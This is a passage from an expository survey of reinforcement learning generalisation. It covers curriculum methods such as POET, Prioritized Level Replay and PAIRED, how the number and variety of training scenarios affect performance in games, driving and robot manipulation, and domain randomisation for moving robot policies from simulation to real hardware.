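The order matters because a walker has to get past one hurdle to practise on the next. Suppose half the hurdles are low, half are high, and a beginner can clear only the low ones. In random order, it clears about one hurdle on average before a high one stops it. If five low hurdles come first, it can practise on all five. A course of only high hurdles would be worse, because the walker learns only if it sometimes clears a hurdle by chance, and it would rarely clear a very tall one. The comparison shows faster learning in a representative policy,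 but it doesn't establish that training on mixed hurdles would have stayed stuck for good.

In a second experiment, Heess and colleagues tested robustness by training walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles, then changing conditions that the policies couldn't observe directly: ground friction, surface rubble, motor strength and slope. Hurdle-trained policies tended to keep more of their return, but the paper reports a notable advantage only "in some cases", again for representative policies. Hurdle courses are harder than flat ground as well as more varied, so we can't tell from this result how much of the advantage came from variety. A policy trained on one fixed hurdle course would have been a useful control.

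Varied terrain doesn't reliably prevent local optima. The humanoid often got stuck in them, and its results varied widely between seeds even with the same training settings. Some runs learned more slowly and ended with lower returns, which suggested a local optimum, while others reached similar returns with different gaits. Heess and colleagues obtained several good humanoid policies for each terrain, but they don't claim that varied environments are sufficient.

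### Moving a policy to another course and back

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, give more direct evidence of local optima and of a way out of them. Their two-legged walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. They trained new policies directly on three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. Jumping badly scores worse than standing still, so small changes to the policy didn't lead the walkers to jump well.

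Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a policy and move it towards the ones that score well. The method maximises the average return over those copies, so it already smooths the objective to some extent. This smoothing, which averages over neighbouring policies rather than over scenarios, wasn't enough to get a walker across a gap.

POET had generated and solved all three courses itself. It keeps a list of courses, each paired with its own policy, and starts with flat ground and an untrained policy. It then repeats these steps:

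1. Make new courses by randomly altering ones on which the paired policy already scores at least 200. Keep a new course only if an existing policy scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and give priority to unfamiliar ones.
2. Train each policy on its own course.
3. Every so often, try the policies from all the other courses on each course. If one of them does better than the current policy, it takes over.
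4. When the list is full, drop the oldest courses.

In one run, the policy on flat ground moved forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps and started it with a copy of this policy. The crouching walker kept stumbling, and after several hundred iterations it had learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright policy back to flat ground, where it scored better than the original. After further training it reached a score of 349, while the crouching policy reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. In a separate run, continuing to train the crouching policy for 3,000 iterations without transfer brought no substantial change.

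In the example of the two gaits, by contrast, the upright gait was already better on flat ground, so the stumps didn't have to change which gait was better. They allowed training to reach the upright gait, because crouching no longer worked well enough.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether steadily increasing the difficulty would have been enough. They started policies on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a course that POET had solved, allowing as many training steps as POET had used to reach it. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of course, but the policies fell well short on the other two. In three runs of POET without transfer, no policy solved a course in the hardest class. Each run of the full version had about 19,000 rounds of attempted transfer, and in about half of them a policy from another course replaced the current one. Policies therefore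 often benefited from practice on a different course, which was not necessarily an easier version of the same one.

The comparison favours POET because every target was a course that it had already solved. Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. POET produces a collection of specialised policies, each trained on a course that the simulator can reproduce exactly. The results are good evidence about escaping local optima, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether any single policy generalised to new courses.

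### Choosing levels for one policy

Other methods train a single policy and choose its scenarios as it improves. Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges of a simulator's settings. Self-play needs no separate selector, because the opponents improve along with the policy. The methods below choose among levels of a game or maze.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, need no control over how the simulator generates a level, only the ability to load the same level again. Their method relies on a prediction that many reinforcement learning algorithms already make, of how much reward is still to come. It works as follows:

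1. At the start of an episode, choose at random between a new level and a replay of an old one. Replays become more frequent as fewer unseen levels remain.
2. Run the policy on the level and train on the result.
3. Give the level a score equal to the average size of the prediction errors during the episode.
4. Choose later replays mainly by score, but sometimes by how long ago a level last came up, because old scores describe an older policy.

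The probability of replaying a level is

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}} + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}}$$

where ρ sets how much the age of the score counts. On the Procgen games, Jiang and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 and gave the level ranked k-th by score a weight of (1/k)¹⁰. The second-ranked level therefore has less than a thousandth of the weight of the first, and about 90% of replays go to the top level until its score changes.

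Prediction errors should be small on levels that the policy always solves or always fails, because the outcome is easy to predict. They should be largest on levels that the policy has begun to solve but still sometimes fails. In maze games with levels of known difficulty, the method moved towards harder levels during training, although it had no access to the difficulties.

With 200 training levels per game, replaying levels according to their scores and the age of those scores raised the average return on new Procgen levels to 128% of what uniform sampling achieved. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of 16 games. Both methods used the same 200 levels, so the gain came from when and how often each level appeared. Replaying levels by score alone, without accounting for old scores, brought no gain. In one maze game, a policy trained with the replay method on 6,000 levels did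 better on new levels than a policy trained on levels sampled uniformly from about 4 billion.

Replay can't produce a level that the simulator almost never generates. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train a network to build the levels. Random placement of blocks rarely creates anything like a maze with corridors. Rewarding the level builder whenever the policy fails doesn't work either, because the easiest way to make a policy fail is to wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the builder for the policy's regret. Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown, so a second policy provides an estimate:

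1. The builder places the start, the goal and the obstacles.
2. The policy in training, called the protagonist, attempts the level several times, and so does a second policy, called the antagonist.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the builder and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

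The builder earns nothing if the goal is walled off, because both policies then earn 0, or if both policies solve the level easily. If the antagonist reaches 0.9 on a level and the protagonist averages 0.2, the builder earns the difference, 0.7. When returns are higher for faster solutions, the builder does best with the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, so the levels become harder as the protagonist improves. Training may never reach an equilibrium, but Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks do reach one, with the builder and antagonist responding as well as they jointly can, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

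The policies were tested on mazes designed by a person. On one called Labyrinth, policies trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained with a builder rewarded when the policy failed and none for those trained with random placement. On a harder maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. All the methods did well on simple layouts with a different number of blocks. Methods that generate levels at random and keep the useful ones later overtook PAIRED, though *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports changes to PAIRED's training that make it comparable with them.

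Selection by regret could also help when a cue holds in almost every scenario the generator produces. Suppose one address in 10,000 is on the left-hand side of the street. A delivery car that always stops on the right loses only about 0.01 points on average, which will hardly affect training, but its regret on the left-hand trip is close to 100. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares regret-based selection with random sampling on this kind of problem. One of its two methods can only replay a rare scenario after the generator has produced one, while the other also edits scenarios to make similar ones. Neither would help if the simulator couldn't produce a left-hand address.

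### Can selection beat random sampling?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that these methods often don't select the levels they are meant to select. In a simulated navigation task with four robots, the leading methods failed to beat plain random sampling. The researchers then examined the levels stored for replay in the single-robot version. With one common estimate of regret, the policy was spending much of its training on levels it had mastered. The robot already solved the median level in Prioritized Level Replay's store 98% of the time. For ACCEL, a related method that makes small edits to high-scoring levels, the figure was 100%.

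Their explanation is that the robot sees only part of its surroundings, so its predictions of future reward are poor, and estimates of regret based on those predictions are noisy. They tried a simpler score. If a policy solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

The score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and provides something to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.02 at p = 0.98, and 0 for a level that the policy always or never solves. The method periodically runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores, and trains on them, sometimes with random levels mixed in.

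The new method did better than random sampling and the existing selection methods, but the size of its advantage depends on the test. All the single-robot policies performed similarly on average over 10,000 random solvable levels, while the new method was clearly ahead on each policy's own worst levels. For a delivery car that mostly drives ordinary trips, choosing training scenarios might barely change the average return but matter a great deal on the hardest 1% of trips.

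In the single-robot task, where the researchers could calculate something close to true regret, selecting levels by regret worked about as well as selecting them by learnability, so the results don't count against regret itself. That test used only solvable levels, and the same score did badly when impossible levels were included because it kept selecting them. Rutherford and colleagues didn't test Procgen, so their results don't overturn the earlier gains there. In two of their environments, even choosing uniformly among levels that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails beat the older selection methods, so a good part of the benefit seems to come from discarding levels that the policy always solves or always fails.

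Their score applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and estimating p takes extra simulation. With one robot, training took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random sampling. The four-robot comparison gave each method the same number of training updates, which on one machine took about 25 hours with the new method and 18 with ACCEL.

Some later researchers have adopted learnability, and others have revised the estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the p(1 − p) score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage, and reports that it improved on existing estimates in every selection method tested. *TRACED* (2025) also revises the estimate, and describes another method, CENIE, that favours unfamiliar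 levels as well as levels with high regret. Beating older estimates of regret is weaker evidence than beating random sampling, which takes no work to set up and is the comparison a developer needs.

### Racing drones on tracks that change

*Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) applied adaptive selection to a physical task, flying a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. Training began on a simple oval with eight gates, copied into 100 parallel simulations. A second policy then changed the gates in each copy, moving them up to a metre sideways and turning them up to six degrees at a time. Its reward was highest for tracks in the harder half of the current set, excluding the hardest tenth. If the drone failed a track completely in three evaluations in a row, that copy went back to the oval.

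The researchers tested the resulting policy on six new tracks in simulation. For comparison, they trained a policy on random changes to the same oval, and a specialist on each test track. These are the lap times in seconds:

| Test track | Specialist on that track | Adapted changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Kidney | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Big S | 9.2 | 7.5 | Failed |
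| 3D Figure 8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | Failed |
| 3D Big S | 10.2 | 9.8 | Failed |
| Twist | 7.4 | 10.2 | Failed |

A policy trained only on the oval failed on all six tracks. The policy trained on adapted tracks completed all six, and also flew a real drone around each one for nine laps without a failure. It could also fly through gates moving at 0.6 metres per second, which were not in its training, although its success rate fell to 31% at 0.75 metres per second. Its inputs probably explain part of this success. The policy observes the positions of the next two gates relative to the drone, so a new track consists largely of familiar pairs of gates.

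On four tracks the specialist was faster, as the example of the two gaits would suggest, because a policy that has to fly only one track can give up everything else for speed. But on the two S-shaped tracks the generalist beat the specialists trained on them, so their training hadn't found the best policy. Like the crouching walker, these specialists may have been stuck in local optima that practice on other tracks helped the generalist avoid. They may instead have needed more training, and Wang and colleagues don't investigate which explanation is right.

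The comparison with random changes is fair in that both policies started from the same oval, but it tests only one way to randomise. Randomly moved gates can form tracks that are impossible to fly or useless for practice. A generator that drew complete, flyable tracks from the start might have done better.

### When variety makes training worse

One network has to serve every scenario, so an update that helps in one can do harm in another. This is interference between tasks. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which a small change to the network raises the return in scenario i fastest. If training takes a small step of size η along the average gradient ḡ, the return in scenario i changes by about

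$$\eta\; g_i \cdot \bar{g}$$

A network with two parameters might have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) on two scenarios. Their average is (0.1, 0.3), and a step along it with learning rate η raises both returns by 0.1η. A step on either scenario alone would raise that scenario's return by η, ten times as much. If the second scenario's rewards were three times as large, its gradient would be (−2.4, 1.8) and the average would be (−0.7, 0.9). A step along this average would lower the first return by 0.7η. So a scenario with large rewards can dominate training, which is a reason to put returns from different scenarios on a similar scale.

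Interference is also a reason to be careful about adding scenarios faster than a policy can learn them. Wang and colleagues warn that training a drone directly on a diverse set of tracks can overburden it and keep it from learning to fly well. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't test it closely, because the policy without a curriculum trained only on the oval and they didn't measure whether updates from different tracks conflicted. The slower laps on four tracks could come from interference, or from the caution needed to fly without prior knowledge of the track. POET avoids the problem by keeping a separate policy for each course, but this leaves no single policy that handles them all.

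For *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) wrote small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and added random noise to the probabilities of what happens after each action, with new noise for every game. They trained one set of agents with the noise and another without it, then tested both with the noise. In many of the 60 variations, the agents trained without noise scored higher by a statistically significant margin, even though the other agents' training matched the test. They found similar results with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that could teleport.

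The likely reason is that noise makes it harder to learn which actions are good. Bono and colleagues compare training without noise to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind. Most of their agents trained for only 1,000 games and stored a separate value in a table for every combination of state and action. Such an agent can't apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so it gets little of the benefit that variety offers a neural network, while noise still disturbs every value in the table. The researchers also tested a neural network version, but they leave open how far the finding extends to deep reinforcement learning.

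Training without noise worked as well or better when both sets of agents had tried largely the same actions in the same states. The consistent exception was when noise led agents into situations that the others had seldom or never explored, where the agents trained with noise tended to do better. A delivery car on an icy road probably falls under this exception, because a car trained only on dry roads has hardly ever had to recover from a skid.

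## How many different scenarios to train on

To isolate the effect of extra scenarios, Cobbe and colleagues (2018) changed only the size of the training set and kept the learning method and the amount of practice fixed. They used CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for the purpose, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. Only the coin gives any reward. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents solved with two kinds of neural network.

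| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. For the larger network, the gap between success rates on training and new levels fell from 33 points to about 2 as the training set grew from 100 levels to 4,000. The gap shrank faster than its theoretical bound, which falls only about sixfold over the same range. The small network still had a gap of 12 points at 4,000 levels, so enough levels for one network may be far too few for another.

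The number of scenarios needed also depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, agents trained on 8,000 mazes solved 98% of those mazes but 83% of new ones. The gap narrowed to about one percentage point only when the training set reached 64,000 mazes.

Both groups of agents trained for 256 million steps, but those with an unlimited supply of levels saw about 2 million different ones, while the others replayed the same 100. However, the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and in a later experiment agents often ran past the coin when researchers had moved it.

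### Sixteen games, and one fixed sequence

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, because one game could be a special case. A generator determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. Agents trained for 200 million steps per game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then played levels outside the set. In almost every game, they overfitted strongly to the small sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels.

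In many of the games, training scores also rose with the size of the set once it had passed a certain threshold. This is odd, because a larger set is harder to memorise, and in ordinary supervised learning the training score usually falls as the data grow. The scores from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun with several coins per level, show both effects:

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
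|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

As the training set grows to 1,600 levels, the training score falls because memorising gets harder. With larger sets the score rises, and agents do almost as well on new levels as on training levels, so the improvement must come from general skill. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on easier levels help agents on harder ones in the same set. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits later findings that choosing levels by how much a policy can still learn from them improves training.

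Procgen also provided the most direct comparison of fixed and varied scenarios. Cobbe and colleagues replaced the random choice of level with one fixed sequence, which roughly imitates how agents train on Atari games. Every episode began on the first level, moved to the next level whenever the agent completed one, and ended at the first failure. The number of levels was unlimited, but agents rarely got past the twentieth. The researchers used the easier version of each game to make learning feasible.

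In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores rose steadily. When Cobbe and colleagues tested the same agents on levels in random sequences, the scores collapsed. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

The small number of levels the agent sees is probably a bigger cause than their fixed order. An agent that always restarts at level one and rarely passes level twenty trains on about twenty levels, and spends most of its time on the earliest. The result therefore looks like an extreme version of the 100-level experiments. Developers create the same conditions when they train a policy on a hand-built campaign of missions, or on a driving course that restarts after each crash.

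### Driving on generated maps and recorded scenes

*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes the corresponding experiment with cars. The researchers' simulator, PGDrive, assembles maps from seven kinds of road block, including curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. It adds one random block at a time, checks that the new road doesn't cross an existing one, and removes the last block if nothing fits. The researchers made seven training sets, ranging from one map to 1,000, and tested every policy on the same separate set of maps.

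Cars trained on one map did much worse on the test maps than on the map they trained on. As the number of training maps grew, more test drives reached their destination, and fewer crashed into other vehicles or left the road. With the largest training sets, test performance could match training performance. The pattern held for two learning algorithms.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues scattered obstacles on the road and counted crashes instead of ending the episode at the first one. Policies trained on few maps crashed rarely on those maps but often on new ones. The same happened even with an algorithm that adjusts the crash penalty during training to keep crashes below a set limit, although its policies crashed roughly half as often on new maps as policies trained with a fixed penalty. A low crash count on the training maps is therefore poor evidence that a policy will drive safely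 on new ones.

The same group's next simulator, *MetaDrive*, can also load real road scenes. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) again found that policies trained on more generated maps succeeded more often and crashed less on new generated maps. But these policies did no better than the others on real scenes from Waymo, the driverless car company. When the researchers replaced generated scenes with real ones, keeping each training set at 100 scenes, test success rose with the share of real scenes.

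With enough recorded scenes, a policy can train entirely on real road layouts. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained policies on nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset. They used self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars in a scene, and each car had to reach the point where the real driver ended up. The training sets contained 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 scenes. With 10,000 or more, there was no significant gap between performance on the training scenes and on new ones.

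The policy trained on 10,000 scenes got 99.81% of cars to their goals in 10,000 held-out scenes, with 0.44% colliding and 0.31% leaving the road. The figures on training scenes were almost identical. The network has only about 50,000 parameters, and training took a day on one graphics processor.

These averages make the policy look slightly better than it is, because many cars start right next to their goals. Excluding those cars, 99.4% reach the goal, 0.5% collide and 0.6% leave the road. Few cars fail, but each scene contains many cars, so about 9% of scenes had at least one failure. The worst scenes tended to have unusual layouts, such as roundabouts and tight corners, or crowded traffic where one car has to yield to another. The dataset's scenes are short, and the experiment left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

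Cornelisse and colleagues also edited 13 test scenes to put the goals behind the cars. Success fell from 100% to 53.5%. In the recordings, less than 1% of cars make a U-turn and about 1% reverse, mostly to pull out of a parking space. Adding more scenes from the same source doesn't change those proportions. Fifteen minutes of further training on the 13 edited scenes raised success on them to 100%. The policy could evidently learn the manoeuvre quickly with practice, but a test on the scenes it had just practised doesn't show that it could turn round elsewhere.

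### More scenarios or more kinds of scenario

A training set can grow enormously without containing anything new. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, separate the two by giving every policy as many maps as it can use and varying only their kind. A simulated robot has to cross a map using a laser scanner. One generator scatters obstacles in open space, one builds mazes, one builds irregular networks of corridors, and one assembles tiles into layouts such as warehouses and caverns. Four policies trained on one generator each, and a fifth trained on all four. Each had 100 million steps of practice and new maps every million steps. These are the success rates, in per cent, on 1,000 test maps from each generator:

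| Trained on | Open space | Mazes | Corridors | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained in open space had never needed to go round a wall, and in mazes it drove straight at the goal and crashed in 96.7% of episodes. Training it on more open maps would hardly have helped, since it already solved 99.5% of new ones. The policy trained in mazes, which are harder, also failed in some open-space episodes. It had learned to drive fast between walls, and in open space it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

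The policy trained on all four generators did at least as well as the specialists on mazes and corridors, and came within half a point of them on the other two, even though it had only a quarter of the practice on each kind of map. So for this robot, training on varied maps caused almost none of the interference that can make mixed training worse.

Mazes remained its weak point, which the researchers remedied with route guidance rather than more maps. When they gave a policy the directions to the next few points on a planned route, its success in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. On a real robot, the policy trained on all four generators handled a cluttered room but drove into the same dead end twice in a small maze. A version with memory backed out and found the goal. These were individual runs, so they only illustrate the problem.

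How scenarios are put together can also matter. In another PGDrive experiment, Li and colleagues trained one policy on 300 maps of a single road block and another on 100 maps of three blocks, so both sets contained 300 blocks. Each policy solved its own training maps, but the one trained on three-block maps did better on new three-block maps.

#### Ordinary traffic and targeted traffic

In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, mostly at the self-driving company Waabi, found that the best training scenarios were not those that looked most like the test. They built two sets of simulated highway scenarios. The ordinary set had 834 training scenarios in which cars drove along with random traffic density, speeds and driving styles. The targeted set had 783, built from random variations on 24 types of difficult encounter, such as changing lane into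 a gap between two cars.

On ordinary test traffic, Zhang and colleagues' own learning method passed 90.3% of scenarios after targeted training, with a collision rate of 8.9%. After ordinary training, it passed 78.4%, with a collision rate of 19.8%. A standard algorithm showed a similar difference. The ordinary training set was slightly larger and matched the test better, but they point out that little happens in much ordinary traffic, so a policy gets few chances to learn from other drivers. The same reasoning supports dropping game levels that a policy always solves.

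Caution could explain some of this, because with Waabi's method the safer policy also covered less distance on the ordinary test, 172 metres compared with 229. But caution can't explain all of it, because with the standard algorithm the policy with targeted training drove both further and more safely.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of targeted scenarios from 1% of the set to all of it, keeping the number of simulation steps fixed. The pass rate and the distance covered soon levelled off, while measures of safety kept improving. A team that plots only the pass rate may therefore stop adding scenarios too early.

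Varying the other drivers' behaviour helped more than varying the roads. With the total number of scenarios fixed, varying only the drivers' behaviour gave a pass rate of 87.2%, while varying only the roads gave 73.8%. Varying both gave 86.5%, with larger safety margins. However, Waabi's method already plans its path along the lanes of a map, so it had less to learn from new roads than a policy without that help would have.

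#### New places or more demonstrations

Robotics researchers face a similar choice in imitation learning, where a policy copies recorded human actions instead of learning from reward. They can record more demonstrations in the same kitchen or move to another kitchen. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) compared the two options using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. The main tasks were pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad.

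Policies did better in new places as the number of training places grew, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. More demonstrations in each place helped only up to about 50 for each pairing of a place with an object. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports a water-pouring experiment scored from 0 to 1. With one object per place, the score rose from 0.14 with one training place to 0.74 with sixteen. With four objects in each of the sixteen places, and about four times as many demonstrations, the score was 0.73.

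Policies trained in 32 places, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each, succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks in new places with new objects. Thirty-two is far fewer than the 10,000 levels of some Procgen games, but the part of the network that processes images had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network without that earlier training, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

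Further improvement takes many more scenarios. Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score falls roughly as a power of the number of place-object pairs. For the mouse task, 32 pairs were enough for a score of about 0.93, but their fitted curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191. They fitted the curve to six data points and did not test the prediction.

Later studies also found that policies generalise better when trained on more scenarios, but the rate of improvement varied. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), training on more objects, up to 16, improved results on new ones regardless of the number of demonstrations per object, though each doubling of the number of objects helped less. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that going from 100 to 10,000 environments raised success under new camera angles from 27% to 43%, or about 8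 percentage points for each tenfold increase. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that policies generalised better when the same amount of robot data came from more simulated worlds.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used rewards to improve a large robot model that could already pick up household objects in simulation about 30% of the time. They trained it on between 1 and 144 tasks, each a particular object in a particular room. Training on one task made the model worse at picking up new kinds of object. With many tasks, the best method raised the success rate by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and 39 with new objects. Each task came with its own 200 practice episodes, so training on more tasks also meant more practice, and these gains don't come from variety alone.

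A second comparison avoids that problem. The researchers either put one object in more rooms or added more objects, each in one room. Adding rooms helped most in new rooms, and adding objects helped most with new objects. Only adding objects raised the model's performance above its starting level in both tests, and even 16 rooms hardly improved it on new objects. A new object often needs a different grip, whereas a new room mostly changes the camera image.

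The similarity between training and test objects mattered too. Success with forks and knives rose when spatulas were added to the training set, then levelled off as objects of other shapes were added.

### Reading the curves for one's own policy

None of these numbers carries over directly to another simulator, so a team has to measure its own curve. If new scenarios are free, it can generate one for every episode, and the curve then mainly shows whether something other than the number of scenarios is holding the policy back. If each one costs money, as recorded scenes and hand-checked maps do, the curve also shows when to stop buying them. A workable procedure is:

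1. Set aside two groups of held-out scenarios, one for making decisions and one for a final test.
2. Draw training subsets that each contain the previous one and are about four times as large.
3. Train a policy on each subset with the same network and number of steps, and repeat with at least three random seeds.
4. Plot training return and held-out return against the number of scenarios, on a logarithmic scale, along with any safety measures.

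Here are invented figures for the delivery car, which can earn up to 100 points per trip:

| Training trips | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 41 | 55 |
| 400 | 93 | 58 | 35 |
| 1,600 | 86 | 70 | 16 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 25,600 | 79 | 78 | 1 |

At 400 trips, the gap between training and held-out return is 35 points and held-out return has just risen by 17, so the team should add trips. The last fourfold increase, from 6,400 to 25,600, raised held-out return by only 2 points, which may be due to chance if repeated runs with different seeds vary by 3 points. The gap has nearly closed by then, and training return has fallen at every step, without the later rise seen in CoinRun-Platforms, so something other than the number of trips is keeping the car's return at 79.

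The easiest thing to try is more training time. Suppose doubling the number of steps on the 25,600 trips raises the training return to 83 and the held-out return to 82, and doubling it again changes nothing. The team then tries a larger network, which reaches 93 in training and 88 on held-out trips. The gap has grown from 1 point to 5, so it is worth adding trips again, and increasing the number to 102,400 raises the held-out return to 92. If the larger network had made no difference, the team would next have checked the car's inputs, as with the robot that needed a planned route through the maze.

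If training return is high but held-out return stays low no matter how many trips the team adds, the new trips are probably too similar to the old ones, or the held-out trips come from somewhere the generator doesn't cover. This happened when MetaDrive's policies were tested on real roads. The solution is to change the generator.

The held-out average should also be split by type of trip. Suppose the car averages 92 overall but only 55 on trips with a roundabout, which make up 2% of all trips. Doubling the training set with the same generator would leave roundabout trips at 2% of the training trips. Adding 10,000 roundabout trips to the existing 102,400 trips would raise their share to about 11%.

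## What to vary when the policy must run on a real robot

The delivery team could add roundabouts to its training set because its tests had shown that roundabouts were the problem. The cause of a failure is rarely so clear on a real robot, which differs from its simulated copy in friction, weight, motor response, sensor noise and much else. These errors all act at once, and every test can break something. Developers usually respond with domain randomisation, which means drawing the simulator's physical or visual settings at random for each episode so that the policy has to cope with many variations of the simulated machine. They hope the real machine will behave like one of these variations.

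In outline, the procedure is:

1. List the properties that the simulator may have wrong.
2. Give each one a range, centred on the best available estimate.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a new value for each property.
4. Train the policy on these episodes in the usual way.
5. Run it on the hardware without further training. If it fails, look for an effect that is missing from the list.

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) give a useful checklist of what a simulator can get wrong: what the sensors report, what the motors do with a command, how the world responds, and where an episode starts. They also separate lasting differences from noise. A worn motor is weak for the whole episode, so the developer draws its strength once at the start, but a gust of wind needs a new draw at every time step.

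Genesis World's *Domain randomization*, a guide to a current robot simulator, gives typical ranges for a four-legged robot. Its example multiplies the friction of each body part by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, changes each part's mass by up to half a kilogram, and shifts its centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres along each axis. The guide recommends randomising only what the developer can't measure, because a wide range for a known quantity makes the task harder to learn. The simulator runs many copies of the robot in parallel and, unlike the outline above, the guide draws each copy's body once for the whole of training. The number of bodies the policy trains on therefore equals the number of copies, which can be thousands but is only eight in the guide's short example.

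### From noisy simulators to random textures and friction

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea back to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed the "Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis" for controllers produced by simulated evolution. His rule was to completely randomise every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality, and slightly randomise every aspect that has one. Complete randomisation keeps the controller from relying on artefacts of the simulator. Slight randomisation lets it use a real property such as friction without depending on its exact value.

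In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects in simulated camera images, varying the objects' appearance with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the network might treat a real image as one more variation. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on any real images, and a robot arm used it to pick objects out of clutter.

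*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) varied the simulated physics while training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. A policy trained without this randomisation couldn't do the task on the real arm. The paper also compared two policies that could use past observations. One had a recurrent memory, and the other received a list of recent observations as part of its input. They did about equally well in simulation, but the recurrent policy did better on the real arm.

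### A robot hand that turns a block

The most detailed evidence about which randomisations matter comes from OpenAI's experiments with a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the policy had to turn a block on the hand's palm to a target orientation, and it received a new target each time it succeeded. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row.

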